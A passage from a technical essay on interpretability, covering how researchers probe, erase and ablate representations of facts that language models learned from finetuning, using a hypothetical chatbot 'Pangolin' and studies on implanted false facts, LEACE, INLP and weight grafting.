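p(\text{label}=1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}
$$

matches the labels as well as possible. The direction is *w*. The labels decide what the probe looks for, and a probe trained on true and false statements about geography looks for a truth signal, not for anything about chatbots.

A probe and a difference of means can give different directions on the same data. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is *s* + *e*, where *s* is +1 for German-speaking chatbots and −1 for French-speaking ones, and *e* is irrelevant variation. The second is *e*. The difference between the two group averages is (2, 0), which uses only the first number. But the best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the variation, so its direction is (1, −1). It puts half its weight on the second number, which on its own contains no information about the language.

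Probes also succeed too easily when there are few examples. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so with a dozen chatbots a probe can almost always separate any six from the other six, even if the labels are random. The researcher should therefore test the probe on chatbots that were not used to fit it.

### The trace that narrow finetuning leaves

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares finetuned models with their originals on text unrelated to the finetuning. It covers 33 models, 20 of them made by synthetic document finetuning, with four models for each of five sets of false facts. The false facts included the 450°F cakes and wrong accounts of a Kansas vote on abortion and a drug's approval.

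For each model, they ran the finetuned and original versions on 10,000 texts from a general corpus, took the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two versions at each position. They then translated these vectors into words with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a run of the model and records the words the model predicts next. At the most revealing position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the finetuning. For a small model trained on the cake documents, the top words included "Culinary" and "masterful".

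They also steered the finetuned model with the vectors, adding a multiple of the difference at every position while it answered ordinary requests. They chose the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. When they asked the cake model for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". Over the whole set, the steered text closely resembled the finetuning documents.

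This trace reveals a fact's general topic much more reliably than its details. Minder and colleagues gave the translated words and some steered answers to an automated investigator, based on GPT-5, and asked it to work out what each model had learned. For the false facts, a grade of 2 out of 5 meant that it had found the topic, and higher grades required specific facts such as the 450°F. When it could also ask the models five questions, the investigator reached at least grade 2 for 91% of all 33 models, but at least grade 4 for only 30%. Without the traces, it reached those grades for 39% and 1%, even with 50 questions. These figures include models trained on things other than false facts, for which the grades meant something different.

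Even the details may not come from the trace, because Minder and colleagues steered the *finetuned* model. If the vector encodes only "write about baking cakes", a model that has learned the 450°F temperature will supply it from its own weights. A vector that pushes the Pangolin model towards writing about chatbots could also produce the sentence "Pangolin answers in German" without containing anything about German. Adding the vector to the base model would be a better test. If a base model that was never trained on Pangolin then writes that Pangolin answers in German, the vector must carry that information.

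A trace can also reflect something the model learned from its finetuning data that the data never mentions. Another of their models was finetuned only on number sequences, which gave it a preference for cats, and the words translated from its trace included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". But this trace too reflects a general bias, present in the first tokens of any text, rather than a fact the model retrieves when it is relevant.

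Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training document is about cake baking, a model can improve its predictions by treating all text as if it were about cake baking. To test this, they ran the finetuned and original models side by side and, at every position, replaced the finetuned activation's component along the trace with the original model's. If they were right, this replacement would make the finetuned model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary web text.

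Averaged over three sets of false facts, the replacement raised the loss (the error in predicting the next token) on the training documents in three small models. On web text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models and rose slightly in the Gemma model, but no more than it did for other directions. Repeating the replacement with directions taken from the differences between random pairs of tokens had almost no effect in the Qwen and Llama models.

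This is causal evidence that the finetuned models use the trace to predict the kind of text they trained on, but not that they use it to recall the fact. Most words in a document about cakes depend on the subject and genre, and only a few depend on the oven temperature. Losing the topic would therefore raise the average loss even if the model could still recall the 450°F temperature.

Better evidence comes from trying to train models that have the fact without the trace. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 web texts shrank the trace substantially. With 40,000, the investigator could no longer identify the topic on average in any setting. With 80,000, steering had almost no effect, although some relevant words remained in the Qwen model's trace. The smallest Llama model lost its trace with the smallest amount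 of web text, but it also showed less sign of having learned the false facts. This decline was much smaller in the other two models.

Slocum and colleagues found a similar separation between the trace and the model's answers. Training on fewer documents weakened both the trace and the false fact, but mixing 8,000 synthetic documents with enough web text reduced the trace while the model continued to answer according to the fact. When asked which *false* claim they had recently learned in finetuning, and separately which *true* claim, models named the implanted fact about equally often. The researchers concluded that the answers reflected what was prominent in the models' activations, regardless of whether the models took it to be true.

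A model can keep a fact while losing most of its topic trace, so a researcher who deletes the trace from the Pangolin model and still gets German has learned little about recall. The trace is also more like the constant vector that LoRA adds in some finetuned models regardless of the text than like information the model retrieves at Pangolin's name.

### What it takes to treat a fact as true

A separate literature on the truth signal mostly concerns whether a model has really accepted an implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues call this "belief depth" and measure it by three criteria. A deeply held fact should affect the model's answers to questions that only indirectly involve it (generality). It should survive scrutiny and argument (robustness). The model should also represent it internally the way it represents facts from its original training.

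Researchers implanted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: synthetic document finetuning, persuasive system prompts and direct edits to the weights. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. They edited the weights with AlphaEdit, which changes what the model associates with a given subject, such as the temperature for baking cakes.

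Facts taught through prompts and facts taught through documents both passed the generality tests, for all but the most blatant errors. The models used the facts to complete tasks and to make rough estimates several steps removed from them. Only facts taught through documents also passed the robustness tests. Models that had learned a fact from a system prompt often gave it up when told to answer from common sense, or when a second model argued against it for four turns, while models trained on documents usually defended it. Weight edits did badly throughout. They often implanted one aspect of a fact, but the model failed to apply it elsewhere.

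The failure of the weight edits matters for the Pangolin test because AlphaEdit comes closest to writing the content of a fact directly into a model. A model can evidently hold a new association between subject and object without acting on it. Slocum and colleagues had to break whole narratives into short subject–object statements to make the edits, so the comparison may be unfair to the method. The failure is still a reason not to assume that localised content is enough to produce the behaviour.

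For the third criterion, they trained a probe on activations at the final token of each of 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. Whether the facts were implanted with prompts or documents, the probe mostly classed the false fact as true and the fact it replaced as false. Its results were therefore much the same for facts that models kept asserting under pressure and facts that they dropped.

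A stricter test separated most false implanted facts from true facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model, and also tested 20 facts that the model already knew. They trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every fact. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognising what came from synthetic documents. The probe detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data and three of the five about earlier events.

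Even then, the probe may not have been detecting truth. The researchers found that its direction partly measured how normal a text seemed. Synthetic documents use words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have picked out the false facts by their style. The researchers caution that being able to tell an implanted fact from a real one doesn't mean that the model disbelieves it.

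Pangolin would be a particularly poor subject for such probes, because a probe might classify its fact as true even without finetuning. Nothing in earlier training contradicts the claim that an invented chatbot answers in German. In this respect it is most similar to claims about events after the training cutoff, many of which Llama already treated as plausible before finetuning.

### The same content, with and without the truth signal

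In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide a useful contrast because they put the false fact in the prompt. They wanted one model that would accept any fact they gave it, so that they would not have to finetune a new model for each fact. They placed a false fact in a labelled part of the prompt, followed it with a synthetic document written as if the fact were true, and trained Qwen3-8B to predict the document. The main version used 1,025 facts, and they then tested the model on facts that were not in the training set.

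The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When challenged with arguments, the trained models did less well than models finetuned on a single fact.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for a truth signal using a Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation in a middle layer affects the final layer and translates the activation into the words it makes more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 such words immediately after a false fact in the prompt and 0.007 after a true one. The model trained on many facts averaged 0.013 after a false fact and 0.010 after a true one. A model finetuned on a single false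 fact averaged 0.006 on that fact, but 0.324 on false facts it hadn't learned.

All of these models had access to the fact, and training changed how they treated it. If researchers removed the difference between the original and trained models and the behaviour stopped, they would have shown that the behaviour depends on the model treating the fact as true, or acting as if it were, but not where the model represents the fact.

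Training also made the models less sceptical in general. When the researchers put false statements in the prompt without the usual label, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. They also asked the models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave these an average probability of about 1%, compared with 34% for models finetuned on a single false fact and 12% for the model trained on many facts. A shift in the truth signal after finetuning on Pangolin might therefore come mostly from this general loss of scepticism.

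The model's readiness to state the fact changed separately. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the facts after training, but at most 20% of its responses acted on a fact without citing the prompt. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for acting on the fact without naming its source. They note that this may teach a model to stop mentioning the source without changing its acceptance of the fact.

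### Why reading a state is not the same as using it

A probe shows that information can be extracted from an activation, but later layers may use that information, ignore it, or depend on something correlated with it. For example, in results from Slocum and colleagues, a truth probe classified prompted facts as true, but the model then abandoned them.

Sutradhar and Roger tested whether their readout predicted behaviour. For 80 false facts, they asked a model whether the fact was accurate, objected twice, and recorded whether it still defended the fact. The original model did so in 0.6% of conversations and the model trained on documents in 47%, so between models, a lower count of falsity words went with greater acceptance. But within the trained model, the count did not predict which facts it would defend (correlation +0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.20 to +0.26). This may be partly because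 the counts were low for nearly all the facts and so varied little. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the model was less likely to defend facts with a higher count.

A more basic problem with the Pangolin test is that the model can name Pangolin's language under either explanation, so finding the content with a probe when someone asks doesn't distinguish between them. Finding it while the model is replying as Pangolin is more interesting, but still doesn't settle which is right. The name may bring up the content automatically while a separate link built during finetuning produces the German replies.

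A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the model might hold the content at another position or layer, or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. Researchers therefore have to change the state and see how the model's behaviour changes. Minder and colleagues did this with the topic trace, although they measured only how well the model predicted text. The equivalent test for Pangolin is to change the direction that separates German-speaking from French-speaking chatbots and see whether the model's answer about Pangolin's language changes together with the language of the model's replies.

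## Removing a fact's direction, and removing it incompletely

Suppose a researcher has found the direction that separates German-speaking from French-speaking chatbots in the Pangolin model. Deleting that direction is a fair test of recall only if it removes the whole fact and damages nothing else that the German replies need. These requirements conflict, because deleting more of the activation is more likely to remove the whole fact but also more likely to remove something else.

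### Projecting out a direction

Let *u* be the direction, scaled to length 1. Projecting out takes the dot product of an activation *h* with *u* and subtracts that much of *u*:

$$
h' = h-(h\cdot u)\,u
$$

If *h* = (2, 6, 1) and *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then *h*·*u* = 1.2 + 4.8 = 6, so the projection subtracts 6*u* = (3.6, 4.8, 0) and leaves *h*′ = (−1.6, 1.2, 1). The dot product of *h*′ with *u* is zero, as it would be for any other activation after the projection. A later component that reads only along *u* therefore receives the same value for every chatbot.

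If the fact occupies several directions, the researcher first converts them into perpendicular directions of length 1, *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, and subtracts the component along each:

$$
h' = h-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(h\cdot u_i)\,u_i
$$

Without the conversion, the sum subtracts the shared part of overlapping directions more than once. If the list contained *u* twice, the formula would subtract 12*u* from *h* and reverse the component instead of removing it.

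### What to put in its place

Projecting out sets the component to zero, but zero does not always mean "no information". Suppose the component along *u* averages 6 on prompts about German-speaking chatbots and 2 on prompts about French-speaking ones. Zero is then further from German than the French average is, and later layers might respond as if to an unusually French chatbot. The researcher can choose other values:

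| Replacement | Component along *u* | Resulting activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | (−1.6, 1.2, 1) |
| Mean of the two groups | 4 | (0.8, 4.4, 1) |
| Value resampled from a French-speaking chatbot's prompt | 2 | (−0.4, 2.8, 1) |
| Reversed | −6 | (−5.2, −3.6, 1) |

The mean gives every prompt the same value, so it carries no information about the language. But if real values cluster around 6 and 2, the model may rarely produce a 4. A resampled value is always one that the model produces itself, but it supplies another chatbot's fact, so the researcher has to decide which chatbots to draw from. Drawing at random from both groups gives Pangolin a German value about half the time. Drawing only from French-speaking chatbots allows a more specific prediction. If the model recalls its language along *u*, it should start replying in French, which general damage would seldom cause.

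Reversal is a stronger intervention. *Value Entanglement* (2026), a study of how models represent moral and other kinds of value, used reversal, which it called "double ablation", because ordinary ablation had not given reliable results in validation. But a reversed component pushes the model towards the opposite value. So if Pangolin stops replying in German after a reversal, we can conclude that the direction can influence the language of the reply, but the model may not need that direction to reply in German.

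### Erasing everything a linear classifier can find

Projecting out the direction of a perfectly accurate probe can leave information about the fact in the activation. In the earlier two-number example, the activation is (*s* + *e*, *e*), where *s* marks the language and *e* is irrelevant variation, and the best probe has the direction (1, −1). Projecting that direction out leaves (*e* + *s*/2, *e* + *s*/2). The old probe now outputs zero for every activation, but both numbers still contain *s*/2, so a new probe would predict the language better than chance.

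Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with such leftovers by repeating the procedure. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions it uses, trains a new classifier on what remains, and continues until no classifier does better than guessing the most common label. In the two-number example, the second round removes the direction (1, 1), leaving (0, 0), so both the language and *e* are lost. On real word vectors, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds.

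Choosing a better direction can make the repetition unnecessary. Projecting out the difference between the group averages, which is (2, 0) in the example, leaves (0, *e*) after one round. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this method with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. The single projection made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

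The reason is a theorem in *LEACE* (2023). A linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess, for any convex measure of error, exactly when every class has the same average activation. Many transformations make the averages equal. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance:

$$
r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mu)
$$

Here *μ* is the average activation. *W* rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated, *P* keeps only the directions that then correlate with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the example, if the two groups are equally common and *e* averages zero and is unrelated to the language, the formula measures *s* along the probe's direction (1, −1) and subtracts it along the direction of the averages, (1, 0). The result is (*e*, *e*), the original activation with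 only the language removed.

LEACE preserves the overall average, so it can be grouped with mean replacement. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain projection gives the same result as LEACE when the activations average zero and have equal variance in every direction. A language model's activations generally don't meet these conditions, so plain projection usually changes them more than necessary.

### What the guarantee leaves out

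A theorem about linear predictors guarantees little about nonlinear ones. After the 35 rounds of INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same word vectors, and it predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. A transformer's feedforward blocks are also nonlinear. Suppose a model represented German as two numbers with the same sign and French as two numbers with opposite signs. If all four sign combinations were equally common and the numbers were equally large, both languages would average (0, 0). LEACE would then change nothing, and a feedforward block could still tell the languages apart.

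*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of the other when the groups' averages are equal. For instance, a score might always be 0 for German-speaking chatbots, and −1 for 90% of French-speaking ones and 9 for the rest. Both groups average zero, but a German-speaking chatbot outscores a French-speaking one 90% of the time. Even a single neuron that responds only above a threshold could use this difference to help tell the groups apart.

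The guarantee also covers only the dataset as a whole, not every subset of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be unreadable across a set of biographies but readable among the nurses alone. For the Pangolin test, the subsets that matter are direct questions about a chatbot and ordinary requests addressed to it. If German-speaking chatbots score higher than French-speaking ones on direct questions and lower by the same amount on requests, the pooled averages are equal, and an eraser fitted to the pooled prompts leaves both differences in place. The researcher should therefore check each kind of prompt separately.

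Some erasers are nonlinear. *Shielded Representations* (2023), for example, uses the gradients of a neural network classifier instead of the weights of a linear one. But *LEACE* reports that erasers designed against one family of nonlinear functions have worked poorly against others, and conjectures that no general method can prevent recovery by every nonlinear function without destroying other information. So a researcher can only report that serious attempts to recover a fact failed, not certify that it is completely gone.

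### Amnesic probing

Researchers were deleting information from models to see how their behaviour changed before the work on finetuned facts. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method to test whether BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, uses the grammatical properties that probes can read from its activations. They removed each property from the last layer with INLP and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

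| Property | Accuracy of a probe | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information didn't hurt BERT's performance. Removing the part of speech did much more harm than removing random directions, so BERT evidently relied on it, or on something closely tied to it. The individual errors included replacing function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

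The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless list these relations among the properties that matter for word prediction. In a second control, they gave the model the deleted property as an extra input and retrained its output stage. Accuracy recovered to 97% for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, which means that the deletion had also removed other information.

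The choice of eraser can also change where a property seems to matter. The LEACE paper repeats the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the property readable above chance, while LEACE removed 17. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Suppose a researcher deletes the Pangolin fact at each layer in turn and finds a band of layers where this damages the German replies most. The same band should appear with a second eraser before anyone concludes that the model recalls the fact there.

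### How a fact survives its own removal

Removal fails most simply when the fact occupies more directions than the researcher deleted. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) allows that the truth of a statement may span several dimensions. It tests candidate directions by removing them while the model judges true statements, to see whether "Yes" becomes "No". In the Pangolin model, the language might lie along one direction when a prompt asks about it outright and partly along another when a prompt mentions customer support. A new probe, trained on activations after the deletion and tested on chatbots it has not seen, can reveal what remains. Retesting the old probe is uninformative because the deletion guarantees that it will fail.

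Paraphrased questions test whether the model itself can still use the fact. It may fail on "What language does Pangolin answer in?" but still correctly answer "Would someone who speaks only Spanish understand Pangolin?" The researcher should also compare the probabilities of "German" and "French" as answers, since a fact can influence them without changing the model's first choice. If the finetuned model still gives "German" a higher probability than the base model does, some of the fact has probably survived, because the base model never learned it.

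To test whether a fact is still stored nonlinearly after ablation, one can train a small neural network to detect it in the ablated activations. If the network succeeds, the fact is still there in some form, though the model may not use that form. If it fails, that is weak evidence that the fact is gone, and somewhat stronger evidence if the same kind of network could detect the fact before the ablation.

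A later layer may also write the fact again. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, fresh probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers might have worked it out again from the neighbouring words, or they might have turned a surviving nonlinear trace into a linear one. In the Pangolin model the name itself remains in the prompt after the deletion, so a layer further up could retrieve the language a second time. (The model may also compensate for an ablation in other ways, which is a separate problem.)

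Researchers usually respond by deleting the direction at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer model and projected it out at all 80. The behaviour, a kind of derailed response, fell from 21 to 9 of 50 completions in one split of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. The direction therefore mattered a great deal, but something else caused the behaviour in the remaining cases. One possible reason is that a direction from layer 40 may not represent the same thing at layer 70.

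Concept scrubbing, introduced along with LEACE, avoids this by fitting a separate eraser at each layer, starting from the lowest. The researcher fits and applies the first eraser, runs the altered activations through the next layer, and fits the second eraser to the result. Fitting all the erasers to the intact model and switching them on together may fail, because each deletion changes the activations that later layers receive. After scrubbing, the researcher can train a new probe at each layer of the ablated model to check whether the fact has come back.

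Finally, the fact may be stored at token positions that the researcher left alone. If the model retrieves "German" at Pangolin's name, deleting it only at the last position of the prompt does little, since attention in a later layer can copy it there again. Elazar and colleagues left a small gap of this kind by not applying their projections at the special markers that BERT adds to every text, so anything stored there survived. Researchers can check for this problem by deleting at every position, from the first token of the prompt onwards, and comparing the result with that of the narrower deletion. If the deletion starts later, the model keeps its stored results from earlier positions and attention continues to read them.

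### Telling removal from damage

Each of these remedies deletes more, which makes controls for damage more important. The usual control projects out a random direction, but it is often too weak. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical random direction accounts for about 1/64 of an activation's length, while a direction chosen because it carries a fact may account for much more. Minder and colleagues add in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that later layers may barely respond to a random direction. They took their control directions from the differences between pairs of real activations, which are more likely to lie along directions the model uses. These had larger effects than random vectors, which made the comparison stricter.

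It helps to report how much the control changed the completions, as well as whether the behaviour survived. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction changed 42 of 50 completions in one split and 44 in the other, but the derailed responses persisted. Because the control changed most of the completions, the drop in derailed responses after removing the fitted direction is harder to attribute to disturbance alone.

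To check whether the ablation also removed neighbouring facts, which ablating a random direction can't show, the researcher asks the model who makes Pangolin, what other chatbots do, and some ordinary questions about Germany. The researcher should also ask the finetuned model these questions before the ablation, because finetuning may already have disturbed unrelated knowledge. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports this in a 3-billion-parameter model, whose beliefs about control statements shifted after training on false documents, while those of an 8-billion-parameter model were more stable.

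The broadest control is the loss on ordinary text. In the concept-scrubbing experiments, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a loss of 0.69 bits per byte, and removing random directions at every layer did not change it. Removing part-of-speech information raised the loss to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older eraser, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token by its frequency alone. With only the older method, the researchers would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

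Almost every word in a text depends on grammar, so erasing part of speech was bound to raise the loss somewhat. A clean deletion of the fact about which language Pangolin speaks should barely change the loss on web text, because almost no web page depends on that fact. The LEACE paper lists concepts much narrower than part of speech as future work.

### Deleting a falsehood from Minerva-7B

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) ran a small ablation study with unusually good controls. They gave Minerva-7B, a 32-layer model trained mainly on Italian and English text, prompts containing false claims about 25 facts, each phrased in five ways. The model was easiest to mislead when a prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" It accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods in this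 form.

The model made 29 errors across 125 prompts. In 25 of them, the correct name was still among the top ten words when the researchers applied a Jacobian lens to the activations at layers 19 to 29. For these 25 prompts, they used the lens to find the direction of the false name, projected it out at every position in those layers, and had the model answer again. They then repeated this with other directions.

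| Direction removed | Answers corrected, of 25 | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 | 22 |
| Random | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| True name | 0 | 12 |
| Probe for false premises | 0 | 3 |

Two people judged the answers in the first two rows without knowing which deletion had produced them. Removing the false name corrected 11 answers and made three worse. Davide and Collovà say that removing the true name disturbed the model about as much, but it changed only 12 answers, compared with 22 for the false name, so the match is rough. Still, none of the controls corrected any answers, which is good evidence that the particular direction mattered, though only for this one model and mostly for presupposed falsehoods, which account for 18 of the 25 prompts.

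They also checked that the procedure removes its target. On 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, deleting the direction of the true name left the name in only 17 answers, while a random deletion left it in 113. Asked about the Mona Lisa after the name's direction was deleted, the model could still give the painter's nationality and profession but not his name, and wrote that the painter was "an Italian artist named Italian painter".

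Projecting out the direction for the word "German" could similarly stop the Pangolin model from naming the language but leave enough of the fact for the model to reply in German, since such a reply need not contain the word.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. The probe distinguished false premises from true ones with 77% accuracy at layer 10, but deleting its direction did not bring back the right answer. Davide and Collovà take this as proof that readable information need not control what a model writes. The general point is sound, and the result on BERT's phrase boundaries already supported it, but this test of it is weak. The deletion covered layers 19 to 29, where probes were only about 61% accurate. A signal that a premise is false is also different from the false name itself, so there was little reason to expect that deleting the signal would bring back the right answer.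 *What happens when you train models on false facts* cites work by Marks and colleagues in which shifting activations along a truth probe's direction did change models' judgements of truth.

In the Minerva study, the falsehoods were in the prompt and the correct answers came from the model's original training, so the study involved no finetuned facts.

### The experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have ablated the representation of a fact that a model learned from documents and then measured behaviour that the documents imply. The closest known studies each lack some part of this experiment, though it could easily have been reported in an appendix or an obscure post.

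Minder and colleagues come closest, because their models had learned false facts from synthetic documents. But they replaced only the topic trace and measured the loss on text, not whether the models still acted on the facts.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, did measure behaviour. They trained models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who believed themselves incapable. When asked factual questions whose answers they knew, these models said they didn't know three to six times as often as models given the opposite belief. Adding a single direction to the activations of a model without this training reproduced part of a related effect, a shift in the model's preferred replies to a questionnaire. But the trained models learned from first-person reactions rather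 than stated facts. Adding the direction also shows only that it can shift a model's preferences, not that the trained models depend on it.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) starts from synthetic documents and transfers what a model learned from them to another version of the same model. Because it moves the change in the weights, it transfers the fact together with any directly learned behaviour.

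Existing methods are enough to run the missing experiment. A researcher could train one model on documents that give 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes, and a second on matching documents that give 300°F. The difference between their activations on the same baking prompts, averaged over several such pairs of facts or checked against prompts on other subjects, would suggest which directions represent the temperature. The researcher would remove those directions from the first model at every layer and position, ask it for the usual baking temperature in several phrasings, and then ask it to write code for a smart oven, the task on which Slocum and colleagues saw the false figure appear. The researcher would also give it a request that specifies 450°F, to check that it could still write the number. If the model could no longer state the temperature in any phrasing but its oven code still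 used 450°F, that would be the first direct evidence that such behaviour can persist after a model loses the ability to recall the fact.

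## Several routes to the same fact, and compensation after ablation

A model can still recall a fact that has been completely deleted in one place if another route supplies it. The premise that no such route exists is probably the hardest to check, because the model may use a route that nobody has thought of.

Suppose the finetuned Pangolin model retrieves the fact "answers in German" both at the name and at the last position of the prompt, and that either retrieval alone is enough to make it reply in German.

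| Fact at the name | Fact at the last position | Probability of a German reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.80 |
| Deleted | Intact | 0.75 |
| Intact | Deleted | 0.75 |
| Deleted | Deleted | 0.04 |

Deleting the fact in either place alone reduces the behaviour by 0.05, while deleting it in both reduces it by 0.76, which is the whole effect of finetuning. Recall therefore explains all of the effect, but a researcher who tests the two places separately and adds the results gets 0.10 and concludes that recall explains about 13% of it. Measuring in log-odds removed the interaction in the earlier mediation example, but it doesn't remove it here. One deletion lowers the log-odds by 0.29 nats, and both together lower them by 4.56.

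The researcher might miss the small drop. With one sampled reply to each of 100 questions before the deletion and another 100 replies after it, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, which is larger than the drop. Comparing the probabilities of the first word on the same questions would reveal the drop, but the drop would still suggest a minor contribution.

Inserting the fact, as Mueller recommends, has a much larger effect than deleting one copy. With both copies deleted, putting one back raises the probability of German from 0.04 to 0.75. So a small drop after a single deletion shows only that the model can do without that copy.

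### Two pathways to a finetuned fact

Real models seem to have more than one route to a fact they learned in finetuning. The best evidence is in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026 as *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. The paper examines whether a model retrieves a new fact when it reads a name, just before it produces the answer, or both.

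Activation patching is poorly suited to this question because replacing the residual stream at layer 20 replaces everything that the first 20 layers added. If the finetuned model's vector makes the base model give the right answer, layer 20 may only be passing on what layer 5 retrieved. The replacement also deletes whatever the base model had computed up to that point.

Weight grafting replaces part of the machinery instead of its accumulated output. Nief and colleagues run the base model but give some of its components their finetuned weights at some token positions. For a component *c* at position *t*, the weights are

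$$
\tilde\theta_c(t)=
\begin{cases}
\theta_c^{\text{base}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t)=0\\
\theta_c^{\text{finetuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t)=1
\end{cases}
$$

where the researcher chooses *γ*. The procedure goes through the prompt one token at a time:

1. Load the finetuned weights for the components chosen at this position.
2. Run the model on this token, and store the vectors that attention at later positions will read.
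3. Restore the base weights and move on to the next token.

A later position can therefore use what finetuned weights computed at an earlier one, even if the later position runs on base weights. A grafted component takes the current residual stream as input and adds what the finetuned version would have added given that input, without overwriting the stream.

The researchers finetuned four small models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They generated 1,000 film facts for each of three datasets. One paired real actors in invented films, another used invented films and invented actors, and the third shuffled real actors among real films, so that Keanu Reeves might appear in *The Departed* with Meryl Streep. They turned each set of facts into just under 10,000 training examples, using five article templates and five templates for short statements or questions and answers.

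To test the models, they used prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and counted an answer as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens. These are the results for real actors in invented films:

| Positions with finetuned weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last position | All or nearly all of the finetuned model's, in every model |
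| Every position except those two | Near zero, like the base model |
| Last position only | 53% in Gemma, much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| Every position except the last | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |
| Every position except the first actor's name | Better than the last position alone, except in Gemma |

When the finetuned weights are used only at the first actor's name, the model adds information about the co-star to the residual stream there, and the base model's weights can sometimes read it out at the last position. Nief and colleagues call this the enrichment pathway. When the finetuned weights are used only at the last position, the name's representation contains nothing from finetuning, but the model can still retrieve the co-star from it. They call this the recall pathway. Both count as recall at inference in the sense used for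 Pangolin, because the model retrieves the fact while processing the prompt.

The recall pathway doesn't depend on the last token being part of the phrase about starring in a film. The researchers also asked "Who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt?" and ended the prompt with "An actor named". The models again retrieved the answer at the last position. Results were similar on the other two datasets, so it made little difference whether the models already knew the actors or had to overwrite what they knew.

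The two pathways are less interchangeable than those in the invented example. Removing finetuning from the last position alone, by giving finetuned weights to every other position, brought accuracy close to zero in three of the four models. That single test would have been enough to reveal the position's importance. The name's role is easier to underestimate. Gemma still found the co-star for about half of the facts when only the last position had finetuned weights, so a researcher who deleted the fact at the name could easily conclude that the model doesn't retrieve it there.

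There may also be more routes. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, using finetuned weights at every position except the name worked far better than using them at the last position alone, so the words in between must contribute something. Nief and colleagues suspect that the model also retrieves the fact at those words and that the last position then reads it. They did not pursue this, and nobody could test every possible graft because the number grows exponentially with the number of positions and components.

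### Where the recall pathway gets its answer

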